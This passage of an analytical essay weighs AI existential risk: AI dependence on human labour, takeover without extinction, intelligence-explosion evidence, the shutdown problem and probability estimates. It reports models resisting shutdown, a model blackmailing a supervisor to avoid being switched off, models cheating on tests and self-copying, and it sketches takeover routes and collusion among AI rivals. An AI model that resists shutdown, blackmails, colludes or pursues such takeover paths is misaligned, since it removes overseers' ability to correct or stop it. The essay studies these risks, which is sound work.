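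Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. By the end of the tenth year they will have made about 10 million, which is near the low end of Cotra's guess for the number of people AI needs. If the robots last for decades, nearly all of them will still be working. But if each one wears out after a week and nobody can repair it, only about 100,000 of the 5.12 million made that year will be working at any one time. That is why Lee is watching the cost of repairs as well as the number of robots.

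Lee also doubts that an AI would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know has never been written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. This is a harder problem for a system with a fixed set of skills than for a general learner. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable enough system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

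A general learner could, almost by definition, do what Cotra describes, given enough attempts. But it would need power while it made those attempts, and it would have to learn to make chips before its old ones wore out. Learning while people were still doing the work would be much safer for the machine.

### Would dependence make a machine wait?

AI Impacts argues that a machine with long-term goals would have to test all the necessary skills before it killed anyone, because otherwise it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Such tests would be much easier to notice than a hidden motive, since a machine can hide its plans but can't run a chip industry in secret. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also accepts that killing everyone would require robots that build robots. The essay suggests that the build-up might take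 only about a year, but that the infrastructure would have to reach a size comparable to the world economy, which could make it hard to hide.

A machine might find ways to need less. A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it ignores obvious partial solutions. One would be for the machine to run fewer copies of itself. If each chip lasted six years, a machine with 100,000 chips that used 1,000 at a time could in theory last about 600 years, provided that the spares didn't deteriorate. It would still need electricity and working robots throughout, but it wouldn't have to restart a chip industry in its first week without people.

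A more serious problem for the argument is that the machine may not need to hide anything. Companies want to automate chip factories, mines and power stations, and Cotra expects them to do it as soon as AI is capable enough. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how AI might first direct human workers, then run fully automated factories through robots, and finally control manufacturing on a microscopic scale. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AI might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks on their phones until there were enough robots. A misaligned machine could do its job well, with everyone watching and regarding the results as economic progress, until people had made it independent of them.

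So a machine with long-term goals has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it still depends on people. That dependence doesn't protect against a machine that doesn't care about its own future, or one that wrongly believes it could manage alone. It also deters only killing, and a machine may be able to take control without killing people.

### Taking control without killing everyone

Conquerors rarely kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, or one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered within hours. Critics of the RAND study use this example to argue that its threshold was wrong, because a machine could take control without killing everyone. Once it had control, they say, it wouldn't need to hurry or use a special weapon. It could reduce the population over centuries if that was its goal,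 since nobody could stop it.

The reply exposes a gap in the study, which asked how AI could kill people who were still free to resist and hide. But the Dutch example also shows what control requires. Germany had an army on Dutch soil, the Dutch believed more cities would be bombed, and the occupation relied on Dutch officials and workers to keep the country running. It ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. A machine that took over permanently would have to make credible threats, get enough people to obey, and ensure that no outside power could reverse the result.

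A learner might not need to be self-sufficient to kill or disempower everyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee agrees that an AI model could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

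Workers would have some power to refuse, because a machine can't run without the people at its power station. But those workers might also depend on the station for heat and light. Slave-owning societies relied on the work of enslaved people for centuries without giving them a say in how those societies were run, so being needed doesn't guarantee having a say. The number of workers also matters. Ten million people would be hard to watch and control, but Cotra points out that if AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, willing or coerced helpers would be enough.

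Extinction could then follow as a side effect, as Soares argued. A machine that covered the planet with factories and power stations might make it too hot for people. The RAND researchers listed an aim of extinction as a requirement because people would resist every step. After a takeover people could no longer resist effectively, so a machine that was merely indifferent to them might still cause their extinction.

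Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AI has already taken over, and guesses that there would then be about a 25% chance of human extinction. Roughly 15 points of this come from industrial expansion, 5 from killing during or soon after the takeover, and 4 from AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

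0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

His estimate is below 100% because a machine with the resources of many stars could easily keep people alive. He thinks doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of what it would eventually control. A machine that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet. He gives about a 70% chance that some motive like this would exist and be enough. A commenter who accepted most of the reasoning put the chance of AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely. Neither figure comes from data, and both depend on what motives a machine would have after its training had gone badly wrong.

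Even on Greenblatt's view, the survivors would be disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe if it was permanent. Disempowerment might not need a takeover. The Sienickis describe a gradual route in which people hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they have lost the knowledge and institutions they would need to take the decisions back.

### Conditions that people supply

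The RAND list covers what a machine would need to kill everyone. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) covers an earlier stage, when people lose control of AI. For that to happen, according to the report, AI systems must have sufficient capabilities, they must tend to use them in harmful ways, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. The capabilities include planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, recognizing tests, and copying themselves to other computers. None of these requires AI to survive without people, because people could lose control of AI that still depends on them.

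The third factor depends on choices that people make. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A learner that runs one greenhouse and can only move the vents scores low on all three. The same learner would score much higher if it managed a country's food supply, had internet access and could sign contracts. Its abilities would be the same, but a mistake or a bad goal could do far more harm. Companies decide how much access to give, and competition pushes them to give more.

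The Sienickis name six conditions for a machine that acts on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn against treating these as a checklist. A person with a harmful aim could use a machine with little autonomy and supply the planning and access themselves. So a general learner that did whatever its owner asked might be dangerous even if it had no harmful goals of its own. Killing everyone would be as hard for the owner as for the machine, but the owner could more easily recruit helpers, sign leases and walk into buildings.

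In February, the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, said that agents couldn't yet operate alone for the long periods a loss of control would require, though the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Remote Labor Index shows that agents have improved greatly since then. The February report also described a laboratory test in which a model copied what researchers had told it were its own code and weights to new servers, but models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In issue 467 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark has since described a prototype computer virus that runs AI models on the machines it infects. Software like this could survive the loss of any one computer, but it would still depend on people to keep the electricity on.

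Extinction would probably require everything in the table below, although a learner that had already taken over could cause it through indifference rather than a deliberate aim. Disempowerment could happen without the last requirement, and gradual disempowerment could happen without a harmful aim or any deception.

| Requirement | What it demands | Does learning alone supply it? | Evidence in late 2026 |
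|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Persuasion, intrusion, engineering and command, at a level that beats organised opposition | Partly. Some skills are easy to practise, but nobody can rehearse a takeover | The best agent completes 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, but this doesn't measure learning on the job |
| A harmful aim | A goal of extinction or control, or indifference to people | No. It comes from training or from a person | Models cheat on tests and sometimes hide it, which is far short of aiming at a takeover |
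| Control of physical systems | Command of factories, weapons, power or robots | Partly. Intrusion helps, but some systems need a person on the spot | OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's computers in July. Coefficient Giving says that physical harm still runs mostly through people |
| Human help and concealment | Enough helpers, and enough time before others notice | Partly. A machine can learn to persuade, but people can refuse or talk | A few people have acted for chatbots they thought were sentient. Models have deceived people in laboratory tests |
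| Persistence | Continuing to run when people try to stop it | Partly. It also needs computers and electricity | Clark describes a prototype virus that runs AI on infected machines |
| Lasting authority | Enough people who obey, and nobody able to reverse the takeover | No. It depends on what people do and how they respond to threats | People still decide where to deploy AI and what to let it do |
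| Independence from people | Power, chips, repairs and robots without human workers | No. Somebody or something has to build the machines as well | Cotra guesses that AI still needs tens of millions of people |

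## Would people have the time and the means to stop it?

To stop a dangerous general learner, people would need to notice the problem early and have a working off switch. A grower whose machine has started to ruin her crop can save most of it under the same conditions, though on a much smaller scale.

The faster the learner improves, the earlier the warning has to come. Suppose governments and companies need a year to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. If the learner's abilities double once a year, on some measure, it will be twice as capable by the time they act. If they double every three months, it will be 16 times as capable, and a response designed for the weaker machine may no longer work.

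### Two routes to sudden growth

Patel described two possibilities to Sutskever. In the first, a learner becomes as good as people at AI research, improves its own learning algorithm, and then does even better research. Good described this intelligence explosion in 1965. In the second, the algorithm doesn't have to change. Copies of one learner take jobs across the economy, each learns its own job, and the company combines what they learn in a single model. That model could come to do every job, which no person can do because people can't merge their minds.

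Patel guessed that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes useful within about six months. At that rate, a person would need 500 years to learn 1,000 jobs one after another. If 1,000 copies of the machine each learned a different job at the same time, they would need six months, plus the time needed to merge what they had learned.

Merging what different copies learn could be difficult. Training a network on a new job can overwrite what it learned from an old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A law firm also wouldn't want its clients' secrets to reach a rival through a shared model. And merging spreads bad lessons as well as good ones, so if one copy discovered how to fool its supervisor, the next update could pass the trick to all the others.

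People would easily notice if machines that learn were working in every job, but a company could improve an algorithm in private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Without figures like these, outsiders might learn of an intelligence explosion only from its results.

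### Better researchers and harder discoveries

A machine that can improve itself won't necessarily do so faster and faster. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. Suppose an AI's ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each doubling lets it do research twice as fast. What happens next depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

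| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9 and 6.75 months | Just under 4 years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18 and 27 months | About 113 years |

Only the first row is an explosion. In the last row, the AI is improving itself the whole time and progress still slows down.

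Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that the growth an intelligence explosion needs is unlikely to last, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

That increase is weaker evidence for Thorstad than it sounds, because it was spread over roughly 20 doublings. Each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the last, well below the 50% in the first row. The comparison is rough, because a chip that is twice as dense doesn't make anyone twice as good at research. Still, ideas can get harder to find for decades without getting harder fast enough to prevent an explosion.

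Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI made nine tenths of research instantaneous and the other tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part is likely to be experiments, which need computing power. Running more copies of the same AI may not help much either. When Patel asked Sutskever what a company would gain from a million copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because researchers who think differently are more useful than more of the same one.

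Another objection is that many improvements to training algorithms help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of the progress that seems to come from better ideas would then come from bigger computers, and an AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would lose that part. Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress.

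### Is AI research already speeding up?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that the company's AI improved about twice as fast in the year to October as in the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

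Ajeya Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, worked out what a doubling would imply. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimates two to three times as fast.
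2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more. Her rough guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

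Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The second step assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, drops that assumption, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

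software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the labour, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing power, progress is about 2.9 times as fast, and the extra speed comes from chips. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy those chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then falls from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. This would help anyone who wants to slow progress, because governments can count chips more easily than ideas.

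The doubling could also be a one-time jump. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique took longer to produce results there. If so, each company sped up once, which gives little support to Cotra's extrapolation.

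### Seven times faster at predicting code

A second body of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company's chief scientist published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, it falls as much in five months as it used to in three years.

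The comparison is less dramatic if the earlier period was unusually slow. gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A company catching up will improve quickly for a while, whoever does its research. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he says OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

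Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in the loss trend does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

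For a general learner, progress on unfamiliar tasks matters most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. Gains may therefore be fastest on the tasks companies train for most, as you would expect from Sutskever's student who practised for 10,000 hours.

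Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms and surprisingly little from bigger training runs. This weakens one reason to expect slow progress, since a company wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories before building a much better model. But Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, so the bottleneck in experiments remains.

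Progress credited to "algorithms" may also include better data, not just new ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI can clean and select text very quickly, but it can't supply records of experiments that nobody has done.

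AI research has sped up, and AI is probably one of the causes. Whether this is the start of an explosion depends on whether the pace would keep rising without more chips. Nobody has tested this, because AI companies keep buying chips.

### A big world with many speeds

A very capable machine could still change the world slowly. Sutskever told Patel he thought very rapid economic growth was possible once learners spread through the economy. But he found it hard to say how rapid, because "the world is just really big" and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster.

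Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades too, with the slowest adoption where mistakes could kill people.

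People have taken up chatbots faster than that. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But people can ask a chatbot questions without committing to anything. A grower might ask one about blight on the day she first hears of the chatbot, but wait five years before letting it control her vents or sign her contracts. Delays like that in handing over control would limit what a misaligned learner could reach and give people time to discover its faults in small matters first.

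Slow adoption of AI doesn't protect people from everything, though. AI companies are among the fastest adopters, and they can use AI for their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. A learner could therefore improve a great deal while the rest of the economy had barely changed. If it then broke into a power company's computers, the company's decision not to buy it would be no protection. The institutions that would have to respond are also slow, and a parliament that takes two years to regulate a technology doesn't work faster just because the technology is improving faster.

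Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about the pooled route, in which the learner needs people to hire it. Their case is much weaker when the learner improves inside one company, where the main limits are chips and the difficulty of the research.

### Slowing down on purpose

People could also make time by agreeing to slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss data partly for this purpose. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company wouldn't cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

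Kaplan supports shared measures and thinks companies must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, but he sees problems with limiting loss alone. In Lorica's summary, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. They might then jump ahead when the limit was lifted. A limit on pretraining loss would be nearly irrelevant to a learner like Silver's, which would get most of its ability from trial and error.

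Limits on computing power have a different weakness: they become less effective as algorithms improve. Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines international agreements that would monitor only the largest computer clusters, because a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could soon build something dangerous. Suppose an agreement covers every cluster that can do 10²⁶ operations in three months, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a cluster one ninth as powerful could train an equally good model in the same time. The threshold would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have more sites to check.

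### The shutdown problem

Suppose people do notice in time and decide to switch the learner off. Would it let them?

The shutdown problem is hard because the machine has to be good at its job and also never resist being switched off. A machine that only had to accept being switched off would be easy to build. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out three requirements that the philosopher Elliott Thornley used to state the problem in 2024. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The ban on causing the press matters because an agent that wanted to be switched off might misbehave until somebody pressed the button.

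Thornley proved that these requirements conflict for a large class of agents. Suppose a greenhouse machine can leave its button alone, in which case there is a 50% chance that the grower will press it. It can also block the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or lean on it, which raises the chance to 90%. If the machine values staying on at 10 and being off at 0, its options have these expected values:

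- Leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Block it: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Lean on it: 0.1 × 10 = 1

The machine blocks the button. If being off were worth 12 to it, the three values would be 11, 10.2 and 11.8, and it would try to get the button pressed instead. It has no reason to interfere only if it has no preference between the outcomes with and without the button pressed.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly, but it doesn't require numbers like these. For example, if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C, and its preference between two options can't depend on what else is available. It must also prefer a higher chance of the better result, and plan by predicting its own later choices. Thornley also assumes that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about what happens afterwards.

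Most machines with a job would get more of it done by staying on, so the theorem seems to imply that most would block the button. Thorstad grants Thornley's other assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the last one.

### A dog told to drop it

Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks, but drops them when told to. It would rather eat them than leave them, but once Thorstad has spoken, it would rather obey. A machine could likewise prefer to stay on but still shut down when asked, because it cares about doing what people ask. Such a machine would care whether it had blocked the shutdown button after a request, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

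A request is also information. Suppose the greenhouse machine thinks there is a 0.1% chance that its plan will cause a disaster, which it counts as −1,000, and otherwise expects to gain 10. The plan is worth about 9, so it goes ahead. Then the grower asks it to stop. Say she would do so in 90% of cases where disaster was coming and in 1% of other cases. The chance of disaster is now

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%,

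and the plan is worth about −73. The machine should shut down for the sake of its own goals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues built a well-known proposal around this idea in 2016, in which a machine that is unsure what people want treats their attempts to stop it as evidence.

The calculation works only because the machine treats the disaster as very bad. If it put the harm at −5, the plan would still be worth about 9 after the request, and it would carry on. A misaligned machine might fully understand why the grower was alarmed but see no reason to be alarmed itself. A machine could also think its judgment was better than hers. If it believed she pressed the button as often by mistake as for a good reason, her request would give it no information.

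Thorstad accepts that a machine with no concern for human preferences would be a problem, but he says Thornley's theorem doesn't show that such a machine is likely. Thornley argues that it's hard to make a machine that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog often disobeys him too, but "he will not eat me". He thinks Thornley's argument falls far short of showing that a machine would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

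The dog is a comforting example partly because people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years, and nobody has that experience with general learners. Still, Thorstad is right about where the argument stands. The theorem shows that whether people can shut down a capable agent depends on its goals, which brings back the problem of how training shapes them.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

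Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research tested thirteen leading models in what Thorstad describes as the most comprehensive study so far. They gave each model a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, they told it that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

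The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instructions made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% only when they put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

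A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. The models stopped resisting completely when they were told how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting problems. They also stopped completely when they were told that a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder on hearing that. This makes it much more likely that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority.

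These models are out of date, since OpenAI alone has gone from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, and current ones may behave better or worse. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

A 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and his colleagues got more attention. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail looks more like self-preservation than continuing a maths test does, but the researchers had written a story in which it was an obvious move.

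### What the tests can tell us about a catastrophe

Thorstad thinks neither experiment supports the claim that AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, which is the claim that matters. Nothing terrible would have happened if Schlatter's models had solved a few more problems. A model might well respond differently to a request if millions of lives depended on it, as people do. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so a machine trying to finish its work wouldn't necessarily resist a shutdown that would prevent one.

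The evidence does have this limit, but better experiments of the same kind can't remove it. Researchers can only simulate a catastrophe, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that shut down without resisting in a simulated disaster might have recognised the test. So we have little direct evidence in either direction about the case Thorstad cares about, and his argument gives no positive reason to expect a machine whose goals have gone wrong to comply.

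He also points out that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the 13 models. That is reassuring about AI in general, but less so about the risk of catastrophe, because one machine could cause it. If 13 companies each built a general learner, and each learner had an independent 1 in 13 chance of resisting shutdown when it mattered, the chance that at least one would resist is 1 − (12/13)^13, or about 65%.

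Thorstad's best evidence is that clear instructions worked. In a real emergency, people could presumably tell a machine how to shut down and why. But METR's tests of cheating showed that models don't always follow instructions when they have something to gain by ignoring them. The models in the shutdown tests could gain little more than a few extra answers by staying on, while a learner with plans for the next ten years would lose a great deal by shutting down.

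### Building a machine that doesn't mind

Thornley proposes giving the machine no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer time. It could still prefer growing ten tonnes of tomatoes in a year to growing five, but it would have no preference between growing five tonnes in one year and ten tonnes in two. It would then gain nothing it wanted by blocking its shutdown button.

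He and his colleagues, led by Carissa Cullen, trained agents like this in 2026, in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They scored each agent on how many coins it collected, compared with the most it could have collected in the time it had. They also scored its neutrality by the formula

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each length of game. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, the maximum, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both scores.

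Thorstad objects that neutral agents can collect much less than ordinary ones. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets ten coins, while a neutral agent picks each game half the time and averages 5.5. The neutral agent still gets full marks because it collects every coin it can in whichever game it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. He calls this a high "safety tax", which may not be worth accepting if machines wouldn't resist shutdown in a catastrophe anyway.

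Performance does suffer, but much of the loss comes from letting the agent decide how long it runs. A grower could make that decision herself and want the machine only to do good work until she turned it off. The loss would be much larger for a learner working alone for years, which might have to protect itself from storms and power cuts without being told to. Companies most want to build learners of this kind, and a competitor that didn't accept the loss would have the better product.

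Even if the machine never resisted, people would need a switch that reached every copy. If a company had put its learner into every job, they would also have to be able to live without it. If one learner ran most of a country's greenhouses, delivery lorries and hospital records, switching it off could cause shortages within days, and a government would hesitate to do that over a warning that might be false. The grower can keep her switch usable by making sure somebody still knows how to open the vents by hand. A country could likewise make sure people still knew how to run its food supply without the learner, but it would have to pay them to practise work that a machine did better.

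### Rivals, allies and copies

People might have help from other AIs in stopping a dangerous learner. Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. In the past, when one company made an advance, others scrambled to produce something similar. He thinks the release of the first humanlike learner would show rivals that something different was possible, though not how it worked.

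A rival's ability to check the leader depends on how fast abilities grow. A company six months behind has a learner about 71% as capable as the leader's if abilities double every year, but only 25% as capable if they double every three months. Patel's worry about a single winner is therefore much more serious in an intelligence explosion than in Sutskever's slower world of specialists.

Rival machines of similar strength could help a lot. One company's learner could check another's work for faults, or detect that the other learner was buying up computing power. This scrutiny would make a takeover attempt riskier. As Tarsney's work on power suggests, that could make not trying the better choice even for a machine with bad goals.

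But the watchers may not be independent. If three watchers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one plan in 1,000. If they share the same blind spots, they will miss one in ten, no better than a single watcher. Patel remarked on how similar language models from different companies are, and Sutskever blamed pre-training, because the companies train on much the same data. He thinks the models start to differ during reinforcement learning. Learners with years of separate experience might therefore make better watchers than today's models.

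The rivals could also decide that they had more to gain from each other than from people. In 1884 and 1885, European powers that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for dividing up Africa. No African government was represented, and the rivalry between the European powers did not protect the people whose land they were claiming. Powerful learners with different goals could likewise make a deal that suited all of them and left people out.

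Copies of one learner would seem even more likely to combine because they would have the same training, but that depends on their goals. Copies that share the goal of producing as many tomatoes as possible can work together without bargaining, but if each copy's goal is a high number in front of its own camera, they are competitors, and one might report another for a reward. A company can't count on either outcome without knowing which goals its training has produced.

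Rivalry between companies also makes the off switch harder to use. A company that shuts its learner down for a month to investigate a fault falls a month behind its competitors, and might lose its customers for good. Sutskever predicts that this will change as AI comes to feel more powerful and companies become much more paranoid about safety. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce competitors, have already taken a small first step towards working together on it. He would also like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he isn't sure how to impose one. A cap would help rivals check one another by keeping any learner from getting too far ahead, but somebody would still have to enforce it on every company at once.

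## How likely is the catastrophe, and how likely must it be to count as serious?

No AI has taken over the world, so nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover from past cases. People who put a number on the risk divide it into parts and guess the probability of each, and how they divide it greatly affects the answer.

### Six premises multiplied together

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans based on a fairly accurate understanding of what power would do for them. He guessed how likely each of six premises is to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

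| Premise | Chance | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
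| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the chance of catastrophe came to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and a reader who now sets the first two premises at 100% and keeps his other original figures will also get about 10%.

The 40% for the fifth premise reflects the large gap between causing a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith reckons is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence would lower the third and fourth figures.

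Carlsmith lists several ways the method could mislead. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. It is also hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. If AI had just done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the next step might look much more likely than it does now. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

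He tried the argument again with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%, though he admits he was used to his earlier figures by then. When he put low and high guesses into the original six premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Adding up the ways to survive

Michael Cohen worked from the other end in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He assumed that people would build AGI by 2070 and listed the ways humanity could survive whatever came later. He gave each one a chance that he considered generous:

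- Governments everywhere ban dangerous designs and enforce the ban: 20%.
- A small group stops everyone else from building them, using ordinary weapons, spyware or weaker AI: 15%.
- A small group does the same with a very advanced AI that it has designed safely: 13%.
- Hardly anyone is careless enough to build a dangerous agent, even where it is legal: 3%.
- The agents people build all happen to violate at least one of his six assumptions: 10%.

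These add up to 61%, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding them treats the routes as if no two could ever work together, which gives the highest possible total. If they were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

1 − (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.87 × 0.97 × 0.9) ≈ 48%,

and the chance of catastrophe would be 52%.

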